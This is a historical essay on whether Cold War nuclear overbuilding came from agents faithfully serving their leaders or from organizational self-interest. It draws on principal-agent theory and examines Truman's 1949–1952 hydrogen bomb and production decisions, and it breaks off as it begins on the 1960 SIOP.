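# Did faithful service or organizational self-interest cause nuclear overbuilding?

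## Nuclear overbuilding and the two explanations for it

The United States and the Soviet Union built far more nuclear weapons during the Cold War than any other country ever has. In *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, Kristensen and Norris (2013) estimate that more than 125,000 warheads had been built worldwide since 1945, 53 percent of them American and 44 percent Soviet or Russian. Most later analysts, and some of the leaders who oversaw the growth, came to think that both countries had built far more than they needed to deter an attack. "Overbuilding" refers to that excess.

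There are two competing explanations for nuclear overbuilding. The first is that soldiers, scientists and officials loyally carried out demanding goals that their leaders had set, such as limiting the damage of a war or insuring against the worst case. The second is that military services, laboratories and factories enlarged their own budgets and influence by taking advantage of leaders who could not watch them closely. Closer supervision would have changed little under the first explanation, but under the second, a better-informed leader could have pursued the same goals with a smaller arsenal.

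### The size of the stockpiles

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) gives the official American count, which peaks at 31,255 warheads at the end of fiscal year 1967. No comparable official series exists for the Soviet stockpile, so historians rely on estimates, mainly those of Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, which the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP reprinted as *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. The table below uses their estimates for all the Soviet figures and for the American figures from 1950 to 1960; the American figures from 1965 on are official.

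| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 369 | 5 |
| 1955 | 3,057 | 200 |
| 1960 | 20,434 | 1,605 |
| 1965 | 31,139 | 6,129 |
| 1967 | 31,255 | 8,339 |
| 1970 | 26,008 | 11,643 |
| 1980 | 24,104 | 30,062 |
| 1986 | 23,317 | 45,000 |
| 1991 | 19,008 | 35,000 |

The early estimates of the American stockpile may be somewhat high. For 1962, the first year in the Department of Energy's list, Norris and Kristensen estimate 27,387 warheads, while the official figure is 25,540. But the order of events is not in doubt. The largest American increase came in the second half of the 1950s, when the United States already had many times as many weapons as the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union kept building for two decades after the American total had stopped growing.

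The Soviet peak is less certain. Viktor Mikhailov, the head of Russia's atomic energy ministry, put it at 45,000 warheads in 1986, 12,000 more than outsiders had generally believed, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Arsenal Was Larger Than U.S. Thought* (1993). The Carnegie Endowment (2005) gives a peak of just over 40,700. Most of the gap seems to come from whether retired warheads are counted. Brookings' *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* (1998) lists 4,277 Soviet warheads in 1986 as intact but retired and awaiting dismantlement, and adding them to 40,700 gives almost exactly Mikhailov's number. Outsiders' low estimates at the time are harder to explain. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group, estimated the arsenal at about 33,000 in a 433-page databook on Soviet weapons, according to the newspaper's report *Soviets Reported Phasing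 Out Older Warheads*. The later series gives 39,000 for that year.

Warhead totals also leave out turnover and explosive power. The United States produced about 66,500 weapons of roughly 100 types, more than twice the number it ever held at once, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. The National Academies' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) notes that total American megatonnage fell steadily from the mid-1960s, while the average weapon's yield fell from above one megaton (the force of a million tons of TNT) to just above 200 kilotons. The trend in warhead totals therefore can't show by itself whether a country was adding to its destructive capacity or replacing large bombs with smaller, more accurate ones.

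### Too many for what purpose?

Whether a nuclear stockpile is too large depends on its purpose, and American leaders had several purposes for theirs. The most modest was deterrence by retaliation, which meant discouraging an attack by keeping the ability to inflict unbearable destruction in return. Robert McNamara, US secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, described this ability in his *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967) as being able to absorb the total weight of a nuclear attack and still damage the attacker so badly that its society would no longer be viable.

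Cities and factories are large, soft and fairly few, so this goal seems to require only a small force, but its weapons must survive the enemy's first strike and then reach their targets. Albert Wohlstetter made this argument in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research organization that worked for the Air Force. A journalist had written that Soviet aggression would be folly even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each, and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that the example was plausible only because it assumed the ten bombs would arrive.

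A country that needs *D* warheads to reach their targets must own about *D* / (*s* × *r* × *p*), where *s* is each warhead's chance of surviving the first strike, *r* its chance of working and *p* its chance of getting through the defenses. In an invented example where *D* is 100 and the chances are 50, 80 and 75 percent, the country needs about 333 warheads. If a planner lowers the estimates to 20, 60 and 50 percent, the country needs about 1,667, or five times as many for the same goal.

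Lowering the chances in this way is worst-case planning, which means sizing a force against the most dangerous plausible enemy rather than the most likely one. McNamara endorsed it openly. "Security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case," he said in the same speech, and he wanted conservative estimates of both what an aggressor could do and what it intended.

Other purposes, such as counterforce, require more warheads. Counterforce means aiming at the enemy's weapons and bases instead of its cities. McNamara argued for it in his 1962 "No Cities" speech, which gave the aim as "destruction of the enemy's military forces, not of his civilian population." There are more military targets than cities, and their number grows as the enemy builds more weapons. A planner who wants two warheads to reach each of 1,000 enemy missiles needs 2,000 to arrive, and another 1,000 if the enemy adds 500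 missiles.

Counterforce is often a means to damage limitation, the attempt to reduce the harm one's own country would suffer if war came, either by destroying enemy weapons before they are launched or by building defenses and shelters. A study printed for the U.S. Congress around 1960 listed deterring an attack and limiting damage if deterrence failed as separate military objectives. The Pentagon wanted one force that could do both. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, which draws on McNamara's statements of 1964 and 1966, the force had to be large enough to destroy the communist countries as national societies under the worst conditions planners could reasonably postulate, and also able to destroy their capability to wage war. Damage limitation sets no obvious limit on the number of warheads, since adding another might always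 save another city.

A critic who has retaliation in mind and an officer with orders to limit damage can honestly disagree about whether the American peak of 31,255 warheads was too many. Comparison with other countries helps only a little. By Kristensen and Norris's estimates, Britain's arsenal peaked at about 500 warheads in the 1970s and France held some 540 in 1992, and both governments thought that enough to deter. But both also had the United States as an ally, and neither was trying to disarm the Soviet Union. The later American and Russian cuts are perhaps more telling. The American stockpile stood at 3,748 in 2023, 88 percent below its peak, and *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts the Russian one at perhaps 4,400. Leaders in Washington and Moscow still say they need nuclear weapons for deterrence, and they now have about a tenth as many as they once did, although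 each also has far fewer targets than in 1986.

### Principals, agents and Feaver's idea of shirking

Both explanations concern a relationship in which one party is entitled to set a goal and another carries it out. Economists, who began to model such relationships in the 1960s, call the first party the principal and the second, which acts for it, the agent. In the nuclear case, the principals were presidents, legislatures and party leaderships, and the agents were military services, planning staffs, laboratories and arms ministries.

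Harnly (2024), in *More Isn't Always Better*, explains the difficulty with the example of a homeowner (the principal) who hires an electrician (the agent). The electrician knows more about wiring and may have different goals from the homeowner. Together, these differences create two problems. The electrician can overstate his skills before being hired, which economists call adverse selection, and can later recommend needless repairs or do poor work that the homeowner cannot detect, which they call moral hazard. The homeowner can check the work, pay for good results and refuse to pay for bad ones, but checking takes time and money. Slack is the room the agent still has to depart from the principal's wishes because the principal cannot see the departure or will not punish it.

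Nuclear weapons made the knowledge gap unusually wide. Secrecy rules kept most outsiders from examining the plans. Harnly also observes that armed forces in general cannot rehearse a real war and must offer exercises and simulations instead. No president could check a general's estimate of the weapons needed against the results of an earlier nuclear exchange, because there had never been one.

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, applied the theory to soldiers and civilians. Feaver (2003), in *Armed servants*, argues that military obedience is not automatic and depends on whether officers expect civilians to catch and punish misbehavior. He calls doing what the civilian principal wants "working" and failing to do it "shirking", which includes much more than laziness. *Agency Theory*, an essay that tries out Feaver's model on African armies, explains that even officers who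 pursue a policy energetically are shirking if civilians wanted a different one. A general who quietly works around the president's policy because he sincerely believes it will lose the next war is shirking, just as a greedy or idle one is. Feaver's reason is that "in a democracy, civilians have the right to be wrong", regardless of who is better informed.

Feaver also separates two things that civilians want. They want the job done fully and competently, and they want to keep making the important decisions, in substance and not only in name, including which decisions to delegate. An Air Force that delivered exactly the missiles a president ordered would have done the job. It might still have taken the decision away from civilians if its officers had arranged the options so that the president had no real choice.

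*Agency Theory* compares the agent's role as adviser to a car mechanic's. The owner has to ask the mechanic what needs fixing, and the mechanic earns more from a longer list of repairs. Officers have a similar incentive to exaggerate a threat, or to ask for overwhelming force to lower their own risk. The preferences Feaver attributes to soldiers include honor, autonomy, and policies that give them overwhelming superiority on the battlefield. An officer who wants that superiority will want more weapons even if his service gains nothing from them.

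Feaver's conclusion about the Cold War counts somewhat against the self-interest explanation, at least for the United States. According to Owens's (2003) summary in *Civilian Rumsfeld*, civilians and officers wanted very different things, but the military mostly obeyed because monitoring was fairly easy and officers expected to be punished if they disobeyed. They had learned to expect this from President Truman's dismissal of General Douglas MacArthur during the Korean War. However, I would not infer that officers were equally obedient in everything.

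A padded estimate is harder to see than defiance of an order. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, studied MacArthur's insubordination and General Colin Powell's scuttling of President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. They chose these cases because hardly anyone doubts that insubordination occurred. Neither case was about how many weapons a service said it needed.

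### What organizations want

William Niskanen, an American economist who had worked in the Pentagon, stated the self-interest explanation most sharply in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). In his model, the head of a bureau wants the largest possible budget because pay, prestige and ease of management tend to rise with it. The bureau is the only supplier of its service. Its sponsor, such as a legislature, knows how much it values the service but not what the service costs to produce, and the bureau can in effect make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

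Suppose the sponsor values *Q* units of output at *aQ* − *bQ*², so that each further unit is worth less than the one before, and each unit costs *c*. A sponsor who knew the cost would stop when the last unit was worth just what it cost, at *Q* = (*a* − *c*) / 2*b*. The bureau keeps going until production uses up the whole budget the sponsor would tolerate, at *Q* = (*a* − *c*) / *b*, which is twice as much. It stops short of double only if further output becomes worthless to the sponsor first. The waste comes from producing too much, though every unit may be produced efficiently.

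Niskanen's model fits the idea of overbuilding, maybe too neatly. His bureau has no rivals, whereas the American services competed for nuclear missions and had reasons to point out the weaknesses in each other's proposals. Wood (2026), in *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense*, assumes that the services' interests diverge from one another's and from those of the civilians in charge, and judges that closer oversight has at best a mixed record as a remedy. Niskanen's model also assumes the motive that a historian would have to demonstrate.

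Graham Allison and Morton Halperin had a broader account of motive. They wrote in 1972 that senior officials look after the health of their organizations, which depends on "maintaining influence, fulfilling its missions, and securing the necessary capabilities." Clayton quotes the passage in *Allison's Slow "Waltz" with Structure in Foreign Policy Analysis*. They saw policy as the result of bargaining among these officials, so it may be something no single person chose. The approach became known as bureaucratic politics, and its slogan was "where you stand depends upon where you sit."

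Stephen Krasner thought that this excused presidents too easily. In *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), he argued that the president picks the heads of the large bureaucracies, decides who has access to him, influences agency budgets and can move tasks between agencies. The officials who bargain over policy are therefore not independent of the president, and they often don't take the positions their agencies' interests would suggest. When the Kennedy administration was arguing over Skybolt, an air-launched missile, McNamara was concerned with the president's budget rather than the Air Force's wishes.

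Krasner accepted that bureaus sometimes get their own way. He thought this happened when the president wasn't interested or paying attention, and he blamed the president for that. He was also less confident about the president's control over how decisions are carried out than over the decisions themselves. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy personally ordered the Navy to move its blockade line in from 800 miles to 500. The Navy failed to do so promptly, even though Kennedy was giving the crisis almost all his time.

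Weapons programs fall between those two situations. A president might personally decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb, but the number of warheads depended on thousands of smaller choices about targets, reliability and production that no president could follow. Under Krasner's argument, leaders are still responsible for the totals, but we cannot tell from it whether the people making the smaller choices were serving the president or themselves.

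### Stating the explanations so that they can fail

The faithful-service explanation is that principals set goals that required very large numbers of weapons, given what their agents honestly believed about the enemy and their own equipment. The agents asked for as many weapons as they thought the goals required and would have accepted fewer if the goals had been more modest. On this account, the stockpiles would have been about the same size if every agent had been perfectly obedient and candid.

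Under the organizational self-interest explanation, by contrast, agents asked for more than they would have thought necessary if their own budget, size, autonomy or survival had not been at stake, and slack let them get it. The stockpiles would then have been smaller if the principals had kept the same goals but had seen everything their agents saw and been ready to act on it.

Both explanations can be partly true, and the same act can fit either. A pessimistic estimate of enemy strength is the standard example. Suppose an intelligence officer thinks that the enemy most probably has 100 missiles, with one chance in twenty that it has more than 300. If he believes that being one missile short is nineteen times as bad as having one too many, the plan with the lowest expected harm prepares for 300. An officer who just wants a bigger budget will also say 300. A reader cannot tell from the number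 alone which of them wrote the report. Learning later that the number was too high doesn't help, because a careful planner who prepares for unlikely dangers will usually prepare for more than actually occurs.

Krasner's account of the missile crisis includes a real case of this kind. The Air Force classified the Soviet missiles in Cuba as mobile, and its commander would not guarantee that a limited air strike would destroy them all. The following week, civilian experts found that the missiles were not mobile. The Air Force's caution could have been self-serving, since it already had plans for a much larger strike of some 500 sorties. It could just as well have come from officers who applied a standard classification and did not want to promise the president more than they could deliver.

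Several other causes of overbuilding fit neither explanation well.

An agent may also disobey instructions out of sincere conviction rather than for gain. Feaver counts this as shirking, but it is not self-interest, and tighter budgets would do little to prevent it. Jeffrey Donnithorne argues in *Principled Agents* that each American service interprets ambiguous policy through its own culture. Officers trained to believe that bombing wins wars may read a vague order as an instruction to prepare for more bombing.

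Another possible cause is shared error, a mistake that raises the number of weapons although nobody disobeys or seeks to gain. Large organizations work by routine, and Krasner accepted that routines distort even when bureau chiefs are anxious to carry out their leaders' wishes faithfully. If a planning staff's standard method understates a weapon's effects, the staff will ask for too many weapons, and the principal, relying on the same method, will agree.

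A principal may also give vague orders, or none. McNamara told an interviewer in WGBH's *Nuclear vs. Conventional Deterrent in Europe* that there had been no military rationale for the number of short-range nuclear weapons the United States kept in Europe. He said planners in the 1950s had wanted to be absolutely sure of deterring a Soviet invasion and had picked a very high figure "out of the air". He was no more impressed by the later cuts to 7,000, then 6,000, then 4,800. His testimony deserves some caution because he had been in charge of those weapons and had since become a critic of them. If he was right, no instruction was ever precise enough for anyone to obey or exceed.

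Finally, an agent may have several principals who disagree. The American constitution gives the president command of the forces and Congress control of the money. Friend and Weiner (2022) point out in *Principals with Agency* that Congress regularly asks the service chiefs to list things they want that the president's budget leaves out. A chief who answers truthfully may be undercutting the president while serving Congress. Many scholars hold that agents gain freedom when their principals are divided, because they can play one off against the other. Harnly tested this on three Air Force cases from 1991 to 2019 and found that it did not reliably hold. For instance, Congress stopped the Air Force from retiring an aircraft it wanted to retire, although the president took the Air Force's side. By the same logic, Congress might force unwanted weapons on a service. The Soviet arms industry answered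 to a party leadership with no independent legislature, so this complication does not apply to it, though the others do.

### Four tests

To tell these causes apart in a particular episode, a historian can ask four questions of the evidence:

1. Did output exceed what the instruction implied?
2. Did agents hide or distort information?
3. Did agents comply when overruled, and did principals who knew of an excess correct it?
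4. Did requests follow the organization's interest where that differed from the instruction?

Comparing output with the instruction means estimating how many weapons the stated goal required, under the assumptions people held at the time, and comparing that number with how many the agents requested and built. A large surplus suggests that the agents' self-interest drove the overbuilding. A close match suggests that they were faithfully serving the principal, but it is weaker evidence if they drafted the instruction themselves, as advisers often do. If the instruction was vague, the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

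The question about information concerns the source of slack. Friend and Weiner describe how officers can omit facts, present data in a biased way, or declare that an unwelcome option cannot be carried out. Useful evidence would include internal figures that differ from those in briefings to the president, or a cheaper option that the staff studied but never passed on. In the example of the 300 missiles, the honest officer would report the likely figure of 100 along with the figure he planned for. If the organization believed its own inflated number and relied on it in private, shared error is more likely. But deceit would not prove self-interest, because people also mislead their superiors for causes they believe in.

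People's actions after a disagreement are often easier to document than their intentions. Loyal agents may argue hard against a cut and then carry it out, while agents who are protecting a program can delay, leak to the press or appeal to Congress. If a president learned that the force was larger than his goals required and left it alone, hidden information can't plausibly explain why he kept it.

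Presidents may not have wanted every excess they left uncorrected. One reason to think so is Friend and Weiner's study of special operations forces, cyber operations and President Obama's nuclear policy, which found that presidents ended up adopting the military's preference even where they had other credible sources of expertise. Friend and Weiner think the most likely explanation is that opposing military advice hurts a president politically, while agreeing with it is often useful. They say their cases rule out only a lack of access to other advice as an explanation, and the cases come from after the main period of nuclear growth.

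Following instructions usually also served the organization's interests. An air force with orders to destroy Soviet bases will want bombers whether it is loyal or self-interested, so its requests for bombers are weak evidence of its motive. The informative cases are those where obedience would have hurt the organization, because the goal required having fewer weapons, closing a production line, or giving a mission to a rival service.

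Accusations of self-interest made at the time are a poor substitute for such cases. In 1959 the magazine of an association that supports the Air Force attacked "minimum deterrence", the view that being able to devastate Soviet cities with some 500 hydrogen bombs was enough. According to the article, which Air & Space Forces Magazine has republished as *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the view appealed to people who wanted to divert money from the strategic striking force out of tradition, vested interest or ignorance. Supporters of a smaller force could have made the same charge against the magazine. To judge between the two sides, it would help to know whether Air Force officers kept asking for more when they could carry out their orders with less, and whether the other services still thought a small force sufficient once they had nuclear missiles of their own.

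## Truman's orders for the hydrogen bomb and more production, 1949–1952

On September 23, 1949, President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. By January 1952 he had ordered work on a hydrogen bomb and approved three large expansions of the plants that made nuclear explosives. His leading scientific advisers argued unsuccessfully against the hydrogen bomb. The expansions met much less resistance, although the number of bombs the country could build depended directly on them.

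### The scientists' advice

The atomic bombs of 1949 worked by fission, the splitting of uranium or plutonium nuclei. A hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super, would use a fission bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built American nuclear weapons, asked its outside advisers on the General Advisory Committee whether to make an all-out effort to develop one. The committee, chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, answered on October 30 (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

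The committee thought that a concerted effort had a better-than-even chance of producing the weapon within five years. It objected mainly to the weapon's destructive power. Deuterium was cheap and a designer could keep adding more, so only the capacity of the plane or ship carrying the bomb would limit the explosion. Using it would mean killing civilians on a vast scale. The members also doubted the military gain because they could not tell whether the weapon would destroy more area per dollar than fission bombs. All eight who attended opposed an all-out effort at that time.

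Members of the General Advisory Committee disagreed about how binding the refusal to develop a hydrogen bomb should be. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, signed a majority annex stating that "a super bomb should never be produced." They argued that if the Soviets used one, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its atomic bombs. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi condemned the weapon as strongly in a minority annex, but wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge against it. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge.

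Common descriptions of this as advice against a crash program understate the majority's position. According to Time's *National Affairs*, Oppenheimer agreed under questioning in 1954 that the annex had opposed the program itself, but added that the members had told the commission their opposition could not be permanent and unqualified.

In the same report, however, the committee complained that production of fissionable material might be too low, asked for urgent studies of new plants, and warned against dismissing projects just because they were expensive. It also called for more effort on battlefield atomic weapons, and it never argued for restraint in the number of weapons.

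### The campaign for the Super

Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, had started the argument by proposing a "quantum jump" in weapons to restore the American lead. *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, describes how he took the idea to Admiral Sidney Souers, the executive secretary of the National Security Council. Souers found that Truman seemed to know nothing about the Super but was interested at once, and wanted Strauss to force the issue up to the White House quickly.

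Meanwhile, Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, was also organizing support for the hydrogen bomb. He and his colleague Luis Alvarez flew to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, to see Edward Teller, a physicist who had been interested in the Super for years. Teller told them they could help most by persuading the commission to build a reactor for making tritium, a form of hydrogen that the bomb would probably need for ignition. In Washington, Lawrence and Alvarez won over Senator Brien McMahon, the chairman of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Lawrence then asked General Kenneth Nichols to help get the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to state a requirement for the weapon. Such requirements are supposed to start with the people who would have to fight with the weapon, but this request came from a scientist who wanted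 to build it.

Lawrence's laboratory stood to gain, since he had made Alvarez director of the reactor project and the two hoped to put it on the shore of San Francisco Bay. But Robert Serber, who presented Lawrence's case to the advisers, told them that Lawrence mainly wanted action and would be happy for another laboratory to do the work. Lawrence had taken up the cause after a Berkeley chemist convinced him that the Russians might try to overtake the United States by going straight for the Super. It's hard to separate his ambition from his alarm about the Russians.

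The military became interested in the hydrogen bomb late. John Manley, an associate director at Los Alamos and the advisers' secretary, claimed that military leaders had seen no need for one before September 23. In early November, Strauss himself said the commission did not know whether the military wanted it. Later that month, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The United States Military Position* (1949) called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. The Chiefs also expected that some thermonuclear bombs could each replace several fission bombs, which in principle might have allowed a smaller stockpile.

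In *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President*, McMahon tried to show that the Super had great military value. By his figures, a Super that destroyed 150 square miles would do the work of about 23 fission bombs, and one that destroyed 1,000 square miles would do the work of about 143. He acknowledged that Moscow and Leningrad covered only about 120 and 110 square miles and that few other Soviet targets were nearly as large, so he also listed other things a Super might hit, such as fleets, oil fields, airstrips and troops. He began with the weapon and looked for targets that would justify it. But Paul Fine, who analyzed the question for the commission, concluded that unless the Supers were very large, they would destroy barely more area than fission bombs made with the same materials and plants.

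In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) argued more simply that the United States must be as completely armed as any possible enemy, and that giving up the hydrogen bomb could leave the Soviet Union as the only country with it.

The Atomic Energy Commission was split over the hydrogen bomb. In *Development of a "Super" Bomb*, Lilienthal (1949), the commission's chairman, reported to Truman that he and two other commissioners opposed developing it at that time. Strauss and Gordon Dean preferred to approach Moscow secretly about arms control first, and to go ahead with the bomb if that failed and the Defense Department agreed.

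### Truman's decision

Truman referred the question to a special committee of David Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. In January the Joint Chiefs sent Johnson a rebuttal of the scientists. The Chiefs saw no need for a "crash" program, but wanted to find out at once whether the bomb was feasible and to do some production planning. Truman regarded the paper as confidential advice, so Lilienthal could not show it to the General Advisory Committee, which had no chance to reply.

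The special committee saw Truman on January 31, 1950, for less than ten minutes. According to Hewlett and Duncan, he said that the United States should never use such weapons but that Russian behavior left him no choice but to make them. When Lilienthal began to object, Truman interrupted to say that a quiet examination would have been possible if Senator Edwin Johnson had not talked about the bomb on television, but that there was now so much excitement that he had to go ahead. In public he gave only a defensive reason. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) cited his duty to see that the country could defend itself "against any possible aggressor" and promised to continue the work until there was a satisfactory plan for international control.

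Truman's order was narrower than his announcement. In *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, Truman (1950) told Lilienthal to determine whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible, and left the scale and pace of the work to the commission and the Defense Department jointly. The same day, he directed Acheson and Johnson to re-examine the country's objectives in peace and war, an instruction quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*. He therefore ordered work on the weapon while he was still asking what American strategy should be.

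The scientists complied. Some advisers thought they should resign, but Lilienthal urged them not to leave so soon that it would look like a protest. Los Alamos received a telegram telling it to proceed at once. In February its director, Norris Bradbury, promised the laboratory's maximum effort but warned that success was less certain than it had been for the atomic bomb in 1940. A few physicists stayed away on moral grounds. Hans Bethe, for example, had turned down Teller's invitation to join the project in October, before Truman gave the order.

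### Three expansions of production

The first expansion was under discussion before the Soviet test. In July 1949 Truman learned that the military would soon ask for much more fissionable material, which would require new plants costing at least $300 million. In *President Truman to the Executive Secretary of the National Security Council (Souers)*, he asked for a review before he would agree. He wanted to know whether the existing program was adequate, how much security the extra money would buy, what would happen if that money came from cuts elsewhere in defense, and how the military had calculated its requirements.

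A careful principal would ask these questions, but the review seems to have produced poor answers. Hewlett and Duncan write that Lilienthal gave up hope of basing the report on military strategy, and that almost all the information in the working group went from the civilians to the Defense Department. Truman approved the expansion on October 19, less than a month after announcing the Soviet explosion, but he held back on money, making the commission start with $30 million from funds it already had.

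Truman started the second expansion himself. On August 8, 1950, six weeks into the Korean War, he ordered the commission and the Defense Department to study how to increase output. They recommended a new uranium plant, which the commission later built at Paducah, Kentucky, and three more reactors for its Savannah River plant in South Carolina. The expansion cost $1.4 billion, about as much as all the Manhattan Project's facilities.

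The third and most expensive expansion began in Congress. McMahon called for a rapid expansion in September 1951, and the Joint Chiefs drew up a statement of requirements at his request. They wanted 50 percent more plutonium and 150 percent more enriched uranium than the plants already planned would supply. *Memorandum for the President* (1952), the minutes of Truman's meeting on January 16, 1952, records Secretary of Defense Robert Lovett's argument. He said that existing and planned plants would meet the services' minimum requirements in 1965, and that spending another $5 billion would meet them five years earlier, in 1960.

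Truman and his officials did question the plan. He asked about the chances of disarmament and about waste. Charles Wilson, who directed defense mobilization, asked whether better technology in the existing plants could close the gap, and Dean, by then the commission's chairman, replied that it could not do so in time. They paid too little attention to the dates. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, expected the danger point in about 1955, when the Soviet Union could use atomic weapons on the battlefield. Dean did not expect results from the new plants until 1957 or 1958, and then only if they received very high priority. Truman approved the expansion before the meeting ended.

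### War plans or factory capacity?

American planners in these years appear to have derived their bomb requirements partly from war plans, by listing targets, deciding how badly to damage each one and counting the bombs needed. They also seem to have worked in the other direction, finding out how many bombs the plants could make and then finding targets for them.

In a paper for the Naval Historical Center's *More Bang for the Buck* (1994), David Alan Rosenberg, a historian of American nuclear planning, traces how the targets changed. A 1948 plan assigned 133 bombs to 70 Soviet cities. Planners chose urban industry partly because they had few bombs and cities were the most rewarding targets within reach. By 1950, according to later estimates, the stockpile held nearly three times as many bombs as that plan used. By then the Joint Chiefs had added targets whose destruction would slow a Soviet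 invasion of Western Europe. In August 1950 they gave first priority to destroying the Soviet Union's ability to deliver atomic bombs. That category included about 960 airfields by 1955 and greatly raised the estimated requirements.

The target list grew as the supply of bombs grew. But American planners also added the new categories of targets because the United States had promised to defend Western Europe under the North Atlantic Treaty, and because the Soviet Union now had a bomb that they wanted to destroy on the ground.

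The hydrogen bomb records give better evidence that production came before need. In February 1950 the commission asked Robert LeBaron, who chaired the Pentagon's liaison committee on atomic weapons, whether the military had set a requirement for the new weapon. LeBaron said it had not, because it was waiting for an analysis of the costs and the effect on other production. The commission's staff said they had trouble setting production schedules without a requirement. The commission still planned for more thermonuclear material than the tests would use, which Hewlett and Duncan describe as stretching its assignment a little.

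The evidence on the 1952 expansion is more mixed. Lovett said that the planners had to consider what was feasible and affordable, and that new technology had opened almost limitless uses for the material. But Vandenberg cited a number of Soviet targets and asked for a considerable margin because intelligence about them was poor. The services' figure was well beyond what existing plants could supply in the 1950s, so the Chiefs had not simply matched it to current output. Capacity could have determined the figure only if they were counting plants that the commission had yet to build.

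Vandenberg also said that once each country could "do a job on" the other, all further bombs would in a sense be surplus, and the advantage would go to whichever side made better use of them on the battlefield. This complicates the case for more bombs, because a planner interested only in retaliation could have stopped adding bombs at that point.

### Loyal agents or ambitious ones?

Truman had never told the military how much destruction a war would require, so nobody can measure the production expansions against his instructions. The hydrogen bomb program is easier to compare with his orders. He had told the commission to determine whether the bomb was feasible. Its plans went somewhat further, as it openly told the Joint Committee on February 10. Two weeks later Johnson asked Truman for an "all-out program", after learning that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had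 spied for the Soviet Union. The clause in Truman's order about scale and pace had given the Defense Department a say in the size of the effort. As acting secretary of defense, Foster later cited that clause in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* when he sought a re-evaluation of the effort.

Truman knew the arguments for and against the hydrogen bomb from the scientists' report, the commissioners' divided advice and the letters from McMahon and Strauss, so hidden information cannot explain his decision to pursue it. Hidden information may explain more about the production numbers. Manley and Henry Smyth, one of the commissioners, complained that the military had full access to the commission's technical information but gave almost no military estimates in return. Manley suspected evasion, though the Defense Department may not have had good estimates to share.

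The advisers' compliance is evidence of faithful service only by the advisers themselves. Truman largely gave the armed services what they asked for between 1949 and 1952, so these decisions can't show whether the services would have accepted less. According to Rosenberg's paper for the Naval Historical Center, Truman rejected the Joint Chiefs' first atomic war plan in the spring of 1948 and ordered a plan for conventional war instead. Secretary of Defense James Forrestal reversed the order. That autumn the National Security Council endorsed a paper, originally from the Air Force, that argued against limiting military options and left officers free to plan as they judged best. This earlier episode is a fairly clear example of subordinates having room to depart from the president's wishes, although Forrestal was a civilian whom the president could dismiss.

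The organizations' interests do not predict their behavior very well. A bureau that sought to maximize its budget, as Niskanen's theory assumes, would have welcomed the Super, but three of the five commissioners opposed it. The scientists had also advised against it, though it would have brought money and prestige to their field. In 1952 Dean said that the commission had neither pressed for the $5 billion expansion nor opposed it. Lawrence's search for a requirement fits the self-interest explanation better, as does Vandenberg's account of the three services struggling to divide the stockpile. Each service had its own claim, and a larger stockpile would make it easier to satisfy them all.

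Historians disagree about which part of this story matters most. York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, judged that the overruled advisers had been basically correct, which suggests that the campaign against them caused a mistake. An essay in The New York Review of Books emphasizes that the Soviet government faced the same choice. On that view, even disinterested American officials had reason to go ahead. Hewlett and Duncan partly blame the losing side, because they think Lilienthal and the scientists gave up their protection as technical advisers when they opposed the bomb on moral grounds.

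Rosenberg's account of the wider buildup gives some support to both explanations. He attributes the buildup largely to the Soviet advantage in conventional forces and, after 1949, to the Soviet bomb, as one would expect if the services were honestly responding to a threat. But he finds that presidents placed almost no limits on nuclear planning before 1961, so officers had little need to deceive anyone to get a larger arsenal.

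The lobbying probably affected the timing of Truman's decision on the Super more than its direction, since he was interested as soon as he heard of the weapon and took the Soviet threat seriously. Some of the pressure also came from Congress, which was a principal rather than an agent. Truman had told Lilienthal that he wanted a new commission chairman who would let neither the military nor Congress's Joint Committee run away with the atomic program. The Joint Committee's chairman prompted the Joint Chiefs to ask for the largest expansion of all.

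## The first integrated American war plan, 1960

On December 2, 1960, Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates and the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved the first American nuclear war plan to cover all the armed services. This first Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) was known as SIOP-62, after fiscal year 1962. A staff at the Nebraska headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and land-based missiles, had written it in about four months. If the United States struck first, its forces would send more than 3,200 nuclear weapons against 1,060 aim points in the Soviet Union, China and their allies.

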